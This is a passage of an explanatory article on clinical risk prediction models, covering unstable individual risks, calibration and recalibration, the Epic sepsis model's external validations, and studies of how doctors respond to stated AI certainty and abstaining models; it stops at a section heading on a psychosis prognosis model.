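| Solid tissue | Raised marker | Women | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 75 (30%) |
| Yes | No | 250 | 20 (8%) |
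| No | Yes | 250 | 20 (8%) |
| No | No | 250 | 5 (2%) |

A woman has solid tissue on her scan and a normal marker. A model that uses only the scan puts her risk of cancer at 19%, because 95 of the 500 women with solid tissue have cancer. A model that uses only the marker puts it at 5%, and one that uses both puts it at 8%. Each figure equals the cancer rate in the group it describes, but the first is above a 10% threshold and the other two are below it.

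Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and the risk depends on which one we choose. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. The group with both findings recorded is more informative than the others, but another test could divide it again, and nothing in the data determines when to stop dividing.

The two largest studies therefore measure different things. Pate and colleagues mostly added inputs, so risk estimates of 9% and 15% for the same woman may both be correct, and the range of estimates shows how much the first model left out. Barreñada and colleagues kept the same six inputs. When two of their models trained at one hospital gave a woman 9% and 15%, both figures were usually estimates for the same group, so at least one was wrong.

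### What an interval around a risk can mean

Whether an interval is right depends on which group it describes. If 1,900 of 10,000 women with solid tissue have cancer, the 95% confidence interval for that group's risk is about 18% to 20%. This interval is good for women with solid tissue, but it excludes the 8% risk that applies once the marker is known.

Riley and Collins regard the range of bootstrap predictions as an instability range, which shows how far a patient's predicted risk might move if the same team repeated its work on a new sample. They avoid calling it a confidence interval because that would imply that some true individual risk probably lies inside it.

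Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that every clinical model should nevertheless come with such intervals. Their example is CRASH, a tool for patients with brain injuries, which gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with an interval of 48% to 69%. The risk is high across the whole interval. An interval from 8% to 89% would be a reason for the doctor not to rely on the model for this patient. Intervals would also show which models were built on too few patients and which groups the data represent poorly. The researchers do not recommend showing the intervals to every patient.

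For other hospitals to calculate an interval around a patient's risk, developers would have to publish more than they do now. A regression equation or web calculator normally gives only one number. Hospitals also need the bootstrap models or the covariance matrix, which shows how precisely the data determined the coefficients. Without these, a hospital can use the confidence band around a calibration curve from its own patients, but this band describes all patients with the same prediction as a group. In one breast cancer example, the band for patients with a predicted risk of 20% ran from about 25% to 45%, so it did not contain the prediction.

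Riley and colleagues also argue that accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate itself. In their example, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted model gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the mean of his bootstrap predictions is 4.7%, so they advise against the biopsy. This conclusion is doubtful because, in standard bootstrap theory, a gap between the bootstrap mean and the original estimate indicates bias in the method, and the usual correction would raise the estimate to 5.1 + 0.4 = 5.5%. A Bayesian model would avoid this ambiguity, because its posterior mean is the right number for the decision if the prior and the model are right.

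The larger dispute is over which sources of uncertainty an interval should include. The bootstrap captures only the uncertainty from the sample and any randomness in training. In the ovarian study, a typical interval for logistic regression with 10,000 patients would have been 4 points wide, a tenth of the range across all the models. The multiverse paper suggests that developers could also vary the modelling choices within the bootstrap, but says this is usually unnecessary. It treats uncertainty about other hospitals as a separate question.

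That position makes sense for a team checking whether it has enough data for a method it has already chosen. A patient is more likely to want to know whether another competent team would have given her a similar risk, so a 4-point interval would mislead her. But no interval can cover every possible choice, because its width depends on which choices someone includes.

### How many patients a precise risk needs

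Estimation uncertainty is the part that developers can plan for. The usual minimum sample size ensures a precise overall risk and little overfitting. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, extend the calculation to individuals. Before collecting data, a developer specifies the main inputs, how they are distributed among patients, and a plausible logistic regression. The expected 95% interval for a patient's log-odds is then

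logit(p) ± 1.96 · √(x′ I⁻¹ x / n),

where x is the list of her inputs, preceded by a 1 for the intercept, and n is the number of patients. The matrix I, Fisher's unit information, measures how much an average patient reveals about the coefficients.

With a single yes-or-no input, the variance under the square root is 1/(m · p(1 − p)), where m is the number of patients who share her value. Suppose 5% of patients have a rare condition, and their risk is 20%. A study of 1,000 patients includes 50 of them, and the interval for their risk runs from 11% to 33%. With 4,000 patients, it narrows to between 15% and 26%. If the other 95% of patients also have a 20% risk, their interval in the smaller study is 18% to 23%.

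The example of acute kidney injury shows how unevenly rebuilding a model can affect patients' estimated risks. The usual minimum sample size was 511 patients. The table gives the expected results with 795 patients.

| Ethnicity | Average width of 95% interval | Average probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13 points | 10% |
| Black | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 29 points | 16% |
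| Asian | 35 points | 19% |
| All patients, including other and unknown | 17 points | 11% |

Since the width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, reducing the average width for Asian patients to 10 points would take nearly 10,000 patients with the same ethnic mix. Recruiting more Asian patients would be more efficient. The calculation assumes that the developer has chosen the right form of model, so it does not account for disagreement between modelling choices.

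### Useful models with unstable risks

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a benefit to the population is enough to justify using one of these models, even if another equally useful model would treat different people. The example with two findings shows that this position is coherent. At a threshold of 10%, the scan model leads to operations on 500 of the 1,000 women, 95 with cancer and 405 without. Its net benefit per 1,000 women is 95 − 405/9 = 50, compared with 22 for operating on everyone and 0 for operating on no one. The marker model has the same net benefit, but the two models give different recommendations for 500 of the 1,000 women.

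The median model in the ovarian study was also beneficial, achieving 18% of the greatest possible improvement over operating on everyone when trained on 10,000 patients. For the 100 test patients, this is equivalent to avoiding about nine unnecessary operations without missing any more cancers. But a hospital uses only one model, and some of the 59,400 versions did harm at this threshold. The argument therefore supports using a model only if its net benefit has been checked in that hospital's own patients.

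Riley and colleagues, in the multiverse paper, accept that prescribing statins above a 10% risk may reduce disease across the population even if individual risk estimates are unstable. They add that an estimate varying between 30% and 100% may be harmless when the threshold is 5% or 10%. They still want stable individual predictions, because most consultations are about what is best for one person. A woman deciding on surgery may have her own threshold, and a model that works well for the population at 10% may be too unstable at hers.

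Instability also makes predictions less accurate on average across the population. For any patient, the average Brier score of several versions of a model equals the score of their averaged prediction plus the variance of their predictions. If a woman's predictions are normally distributed with a 95% range of 39 percentage points, that variance is about 0.01. By comparison, the best recalibration method in *CalArena* improved the Brier score by only 0.0036 on average for established models on tabular data.

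Disagreement can also show where more information would help. In the two-finding example, the scan and marker models disagree about exactly the women who have only one finding. Their risk is 8%, so at a 10% threshold none of them should have the operation. If a model used both findings, only the 250 women who have both would have the operation, and the net benefit would rise from 50 to 56 per 1,000.

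## Calibration of clinical models in use

Hospitals often use models developed on other patients. *Prediction modelling of inpatient neonatal mortality in high-mortality settings* describes two scores for predicting which newborn babies would die in hospital. As is common, the scores ranked new patients almost as well as before but overestimated their risk. The AUROCs were 0.89, compared with 0.92 and 0.91 in the development data, but the calibration intercepts fell to −0.72 and −0.33. With an intercept of −0.72, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a real risk of about 11%.

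Predicted risks can also be too low. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a model for general practice on patients at a teaching hospital. Sepsis was 40% to 50% more common among these patients than the model's two versions predicted.

A model used in the same place can also lose calibration over time, which is called calibration drift. If the 4% annual fall in cardiovascular disease that Pate and colleagues found in England continued for ten years, people with a predicted risk of 10% would have a real risk of about 6.6%.

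### Why the calibration curve moves

Case mix, the kinds of patients a clinic sees, affects diagnosis and prognosis differently, according to van Amsterdam (2024) in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Diagnosis usually means predicting a disease from the symptoms it causes. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without the disease. In a general practice where 20% of patients have the disease, half of those with the symptom have it. In a hospital where 50% have the disease, 80% of those with the symptom have it. The symptom separates the sick from the healthy equally well in both places, so the AUROC stays the same. But a model developed in the practice would give hospital patients with the symptom a risk of 50% instead of 80%. Its predicted odds would be four times too low for every hospital patient, which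 shifts the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

Prognostic models usually predict later events from earlier measurements, such as a heart attack from age and blood pressure. If patients with the same inputs have the same risk everywhere, a model that gives the correct risk for every combination of inputs stays calibrated when a clinic sees more old people. The AUROC can still change, because patients are easier to rank when their risks vary more.

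This stability requires strong calibration, which real models don't have. In the earlier example of women with a predicted risk of 30%, the real risk was 50% after menopause and 10% before it, so the prediction would be far too low at a hospital that saw only postmenopausal women. Van Amsterdam's empirical test used 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the AUROCs of prognostic models varied more than those of diagnostic models, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models.

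When treatment improves, older models overestimate risk. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the seven-year risk of diabetes and heart disease that used data from 1989 to 2005. It overestimated risk in a study from 2004 to 2012, when more people took statins and blood pressure drugs.

Changes in measurement can affect the outcome or a single input. A prostate cancer model underestimated risk after doctors began taking twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six. The model was also built on data from a trial that recorded family history for everyone. In ordinary clinics, doctors tend to note only relatives with aggressive cancer, so a recorded family history implies a higher risk there than it did in the trial. The second error affects only some patients, so shifting the whole calibration curve cannot correct it.

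Overfitting, unlike these changes, makes predicted risks too extreme even for new patients at the same hospital.

Several causes of miscalibration can act together. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model that estimates the risk of blocked coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% had it. The predicted risks there were much too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63), although the higher disease rate alone would have made them too low.

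A calibration curve shows how large an error is but not what caused it. The study from 2004 to 2012 also used a different definition of cardiovascular disease from the earlier data, which could have produced the overestimate without any change in treatment. To separate these explanations, researchers would need other evidence, such as outcomes for the same patients under both definitions.

### What miscalibration costs

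Overestimated risks lead to overtreatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that researchers tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771, while NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 206 for NICE Framingham.

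Net benefit, which weighs events among treated patients against unnecessary treatments, puts a value on such differences. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula as

net benefit = s · (r − t)/(1 − t),

where s is the share of patients treated, r is the event rate among them and t is the decision threshold. A model is therefore better than treating no one exactly when r is above the threshold. Similarly, it is better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among untreated patients is below the threshold.

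Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 700 have a risk of 5%, 200 have a risk of 12% and 100 have a risk of 30%. One model predicts these risks correctly, another doubles all the odds, and a third halves them. All three rank the patients identically, so they have the same AUROC.

| Threshold | Strategy | Treated | Events among the treated | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Correct risks | 100 | 30 | 12.5 |
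| 20% | Doubled odds | 300 | 54 | −7.5 |
| 20% | Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | Correct risks, or treat everyone | 1,000 | 89 | 51 |
| 4% | Halved odds | 300 | 54 | 44 |

Doubling the odds raises a predicted risk from 12% to 21%, so 200 more patients get treatment at the 20% threshold. Only 18% of the treated patients then have the event, and using the model is worse than treating no one. At the 4% threshold, halving the odds leaves 700 patients with a 5% risk untreated, which is worse than treating everyone.

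A miscalibrated model can outperform both of these simple strategies and still lose much of its potential benefit. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues therefore advise considering recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve net benefit.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calls substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two thirds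 of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of all stays, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts. These figures imply that about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers also found poor calibration and that Epic disputed the study. Part of the dispute was about the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise.

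In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and lets hospitals fine-tune the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). All four had fine-tuned the model and replaced the old version's alerts with the new one's. The table uses the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

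| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis rate among flagged visits | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. At all four sites, the percentage of flagged visits with sepsis was also lower than the threshold score. If Emory's doctors read a score of 37 as a 37% risk and used that as their threshold for treatment, Hoessly's rule implies that they would do worse than if they treated no one.

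Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not an absolute probability. Wong and colleagues put their calibration plots in a supplement, and their article gives no calibration intercept or slope, although 731 hospitals were using the new version of the model by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

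Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version without local fine-tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where doctors did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest score, counting only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method gives a higher AUROC partly because it uses the time of onset, which doctors don't know in advance, to choose which score to judge.

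Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones.

### Correcting a model locally

A hospital with outcomes from its own patients can correct a model in three increasingly thorough ways.

| Correction | New log-odds | What it corrects | Data needed |
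|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | a + logit(p) | Risks that are all too high or too low | Several dozen events |
| Intercept and slope (Platt scaling) | a + b · logit(p) | Risks that are also too extreme or too close together | About 100 patients with the event and 100 without |
| Refitting | New weights for all inputs | Inputs whose effects differ locally | As many patients as a new model |

Estimating the intercept takes the least data because it is a single number. If all the risks are close to 10%, its standard error is about 1/√(0.09n). With 250 patients and 25 events, the 95% interval for the corrected odds runs from about two thirds to one and a half times the estimate. With 1,000 patients, it narrows to about 20% either way.

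Correcting the intercept works well when miscalibration comes from a changed event rate. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* gives an example from Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the coronary arteries. The developers had added copies of rare cases to the training data, so the model predicted about 18 times as many events as occurred. Correcting the intercept brought the ratio of observed to expected events from 0.054 to 1.00 and the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The slope stayed at 0.94, and the highest predicted risks were still too high.

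Predicted risks can be correct on average but still too extreme, which a calibration slope below 1 indicates. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* reports calibration intercepts close to 0 for a recalibrated surgery model at new hospitals, but slopes as low as 0.48 for some complications. In Innsbruck, the coronary model's intercept and slope were both wrong, and refitting the model improved its calibration.

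Van Calster and colleagues advise considering an update whenever a model is poorly calibrated. Swaminathan and colleagues object to updating a model before looking for the cause of the poor calibration. In their example, Hospital B recalibrates Hospital A's model of cancer recurrence because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading system, the original model will soon be better for Hospital B than the recalibrated one.

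The coronary model supports their argument. If only the disease rate differs, a hospital can correct a diagnostic model without data on individual outcomes by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. In Innsbruck this would have raised the odds by 75%, when they should have fallen by about 65%. But doctors keep treating patients while the cause is being found. If a model is clearly causing overtreatment, a hospital can correct its intercept now and continue to investigate. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has considered the cause.

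### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model can appear miscalibrated when doctors act on its predictions and prevent some of the predicted events. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, which is correct under existing care. The prediction leads doctors to give all of them a treatment that halves the risk, so only 20 have the event. The model now seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the prediction to 20% but treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, similar patients will no longer get the treatment, and 40 in every 100 will have the event.

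*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the model's alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the observed event rate among flagged patients was about 65% too low.

They propose estimating what would have happened without the model. In the example, the treatment lowers the risk by 20 points and every patient newly receives it, so adding those 20 points to the observed 20% recovers the original 40%. The hospital needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and it cannot prove from any data that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not apply to an alert like Epic's that updates every 15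 minutes.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it only where treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong if the treatment has side effects, because withdrawing it from patients it doesn't help would spare them those effects without changing the outcome the model predicts.

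Good discrimination after deployment can also be misleading. In another example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor prognosis, so they no longer get the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. More of them die, so the model's AUROC rises. To find out whether a model helps patients, they recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers. A comparison of outcomes before and after deployment can't rule out that other changes in care caused the difference.

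Sepsis alerts can distort the evidence in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. The alert could then help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their earlier levels, which is reassuring, but the old version had already produced alerts there.

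### What studies report and guidelines ask for

According to Van Calster and colleagues, systematic reviews have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. More recent reviews of particular fields suggest this has not changed much. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, an October 2026 review of models for appendicitis in children, describes calibration as often ignored and net benefit as seldom reported. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found external validation in fewer than half of the studies of sepsis in intensive care.

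Many studies also leave out information a hospital would need to judge whether a model suits its patients. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, examined 50 cardiovascular models developed with data from several centres. In 39 of the studies, the analysis ignored differences between centres, and 23 did not describe what kinds of centres took part.

TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends reporting calibration. Its original version mentioned net benefit only implicitly, but Hoessly lists several newer versions, including TRIPOD+AI, that explicitly recommend or at least mention it. PROBAST, a common tool for assessing risk of bias, calls for both calibration and discrimination. US and European regulators stress the need to monitor models once they are in use but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance,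 according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

### Reporting risks instead of the likeliest label

Even a calibrated model helps little if the software shows only its most likely diagnosis. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a patient with chest discomfort. The third column shows the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for patients with each condition.

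| Cause | Probability | Risk with this cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02 points |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.7 points |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.8 points |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.0 points |

Reflux is the most likely cause and carries a risk of 0.1%, but the patient's overall risk across all possible causes is 5.57%. Reporting only "reflux" discards the other causes and can lead doctors to apply the risk for patients who have reflux to someone who only probably has it. An insurer that paid for a scan whenever the risk was at least 2% would refuse this patient's scan if it used only the label, even though the full list of causes would justify approval.

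Humpherys and Jones therefore propose that developers choose models by proper scores instead of accuracy alone, test the final risk against outcomes, and pass on either that risk or enough of the probabilities to calculate it. Adding up the contributions gives the right risk only if the probabilities are correct for the patient and the other inputs add no information about the risk once the cause is known. For example, if an 80-year-old with a blood clot is at much greater risk than a 30-year-old with one, using the same 10% for both gives the wrong risk for each.

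The probabilities also depend on where the developers trained the model. In a second hypothetical example, a model gives a breast scan a 70% chance of belonging in the "probably benign" category and a 30% chance of belonging in a more suspicious one, which implies a cancer risk of 2.5%. The developers trained the model where 10% of scans were in the suspicious category. At a clinic where 40% are, the correct probabilities for the same scan are 28% and 72%, so the suspicious category becomes the more likely one and the cancer risk rises to 4.6%.

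## How doctors respond to stated uncertainty, and when a model should abstain

A correct risk estimate helps a patient only if it improves a decision. Many clinicians say they want to know how certain a model's prediction is. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), one doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps as confidence intervals. Few researchers have tested whether such information helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals working with AI advice. Only two tested the effect of stating the AI's certainty, and neither showed participants an interval around a risk or a feature's weight.

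### Two studies of stated certainty

In *SPICED-ACS* (2019), Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff whether electrocardiograms (ECGs) showed a STEMI, a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Each participant read 36 ECGs, a third of which showed a STEMI. Most came with a percentage described as the computer's certainty of a STEMI. The researchers had made these percentages up, and by their own count, more were misleading than correct.

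Participants in the study read 74% of the ECGs correctly when shown a percentage (1,868 of 2,535) and 79% without one (574 of 727). The published odds ratios for the separate levels also imply that accuracy was lower with a percentage. The paper nevertheless reports that showing a percentage raised the odds of a correct reading by 6%, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this conclusion.

| Stated certainty of a STEMI | Readings | Correct |
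|---|---|---|
| None shown | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

Only the drop at high certainty was statistically significant. It may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. If each ECG always appeared with the same percentage, harder ECGs could also explain part of the drop.

The other study in the review gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. The explanation was either a box around the suspicious region or a typical image of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw typical images. When it was wrong, only about a quarter of the diagnoses were correct with either kind of explanation. Boxes had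 a clear advantage for radiologists only when the stated confidence was low, and for other physicians only when it was high. Jackson and colleagues summarise this as experts benefiting from explanations of uncertain advice while non-experts did not. However, the study had no group that received advice without an explanation.

The confidence stated with the advice in the X-ray study was a random number between 65% and 94%, so advice at 94% was as likely to be wrong as advice at 65%. With a calibrated model, 6% of the advice at 94% confidence would be wrong, compared with 35% of the advice at 65%. Doctors could then learn which advice to check more carefully, but neither study tested whether they would.

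### Intervals and lists of possibilities

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype with nurses and shift planners. It forecast how many nurses a ward would need over the next 30 days, with 95% prediction intervals. Participants often misread the intervals and felt less confident in their decisions because of them. Lower confidence may be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but this study cannot show whether it was, because the researchers drew the intervals by hand.

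In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses gave mixed ratings to predictions without intervals and poor ratings to a simple kind of interval, but found calibrated, narrower intervals easier to interpret. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the tool if the range had been smaller. Such ratings are weak evidence about decisions, since a developer can make any interval more attractive by making it too narrow.

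The results with lay people are somewhat more encouraging. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people relied on a model more appropriately when its uncertainty was stated as a frequency, such as 7 in 10. In a small qualitative study, 17 lay people thought more analytically about a model's house price predictions when they saw the uncertainty.

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a clear account of how such sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of expressing uncertainty.

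An experiment with a similar format found little benefit from listing several possibilities. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older language model. The last column gives the gain over working alone, with 95% confidence intervals.

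| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. But the diagnoses that came with reasoning were also correct more often, which may explain part of the gain.

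### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Other experiments with explanations have had mixed results. Of the 13 studies in the review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. One favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. The two groups detected disease equally often, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

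Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong, but that a correct explanation misled people into accepting a wrong diagnosis. This could easily happen with feature attributions. If a model correctly highlights a shadow on the lung but mistakes the harmless scar behind it for a tumour, the doctor may see the shadow in the highlighted area and accept the diagnosis.

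General information about an AI tool seems to influence doctors' opinions of it less than their experience with AI does. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 US physicians a written case in which an AI tool advised on a prescription or a referral. Telling them more about the tool changed neither their confidence nor their opinion of how much it improved care. Physicians who had used AI before or knew it well gave ratings about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. The experiment did not vary any statement of uncertainty, and it measured opinions rather than whether decisions were right.

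### Relying on advice too much or too little

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) measured automation bias by having fifty general practitioners diagnose ten skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI.

| Lesions | Correct alone | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Five everyday cases, correct advice | 74% | 87% |
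| Three difficult cases, correct advice | 38% | 54% |
| Two cases, wrong advice | 46% | 22% |

The tool raised correct diagnoses over all ten lesions from about 57% to 64%, even though wrong advice halved the doctors' accuracy. Doctors who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, were better at rejecting wrong advice.

Doctors may fail to notice a model's errors even when they see the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. With 30 patients in each group, this means about ten fewer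 "barely sensitive" patients treated and about five fewer recoveries.

They also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients, when the correct answer was 50, probably because they left only about three of those 30 patients untreated and so saw little of what happened without the drug. A hospital that follows its model's advice closely has the same problem when it tries to learn from its own records.

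Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The advice therefore corrected 139 decisions and introduced 82 errors. These doctors' main failing was ignoring good advice, so making them more cautious about AI would have been the wrong aim.

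### Withholding a prediction

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". A model that can abstain withholds its most uncertain predictions and passes those patients to a person. If u(x) is the model's uncertainty about a patient with inputs x, the rule is to

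predict if u(x) ≤ c, and otherwise abstain,

where the clinic chooses the limit c. Coverage is the share of patients who get a prediction. Lowering c reduces coverage but should raise accuracy among the remaining patients. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends plotting error against coverage before deployment and choosing the limit together with clinicians.

Abstention could reduce automation bias, because doctors can't follow advice they never see. In the skin lesion experiment, if the tool had withheld its two wrong diagnoses and the doctors had kept their first answers in those cases, correct diagnoses would have risen to 69% instead of 64%. This estimate assumes that the tool would withhold every wrong diagnosis and no correct ones.

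The clinic's overall accuracy also depends on the patients whom the model passes on. If doctors follow every prediction they see, it equals

coverage × model's accuracy when it predicts + (1 − coverage) × doctors' accuracy on the rest.

Suppose a model makes predictions for the easier half of patients and leaves the harder half to doctors. If the model is right for 90% of its patients and the doctors are right for 60% of theirs, overall accuracy is 75%. If the doctors would have been right for 94% of the easier half, they would have reached 77% without the model.

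Referring a patient to a doctor helps only if the doctor can get information that the model lacks. A model that abstains when total uncertainty is high will abstain on X-rays from both the mixed and the ambiguous group, although a second look can help only with the mixed group. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty could in principle separate the two groups, but they have been unreliable in benchmarks.

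The rule can also account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tested this with a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from wearable pulse sensors. If the predicted probability is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm when the patient is treated as positive, and p times the loss from a missed case when the patient is treated as negative.

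In one of Bench's scenarios, a missed case costs about 3.6 times as much as a false alarm. A prediction of 20% counts as negative, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72 false alarms. A prediction of 60% counts as positive, so its expected cost is 0.4 false alarms. The cost rule therefore withholds the 20% prediction first, while a rule based only on closeness to 50% would withhold the 60% prediction first. The cost rule generally gave lower costs when the two kinds of error differed greatly in cost and the model kept most recordings. However, Bench counted costs only for the recordings the model kept, and assumed that repeating a measurement costs almost nothing.

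### The psychosis prognosis model

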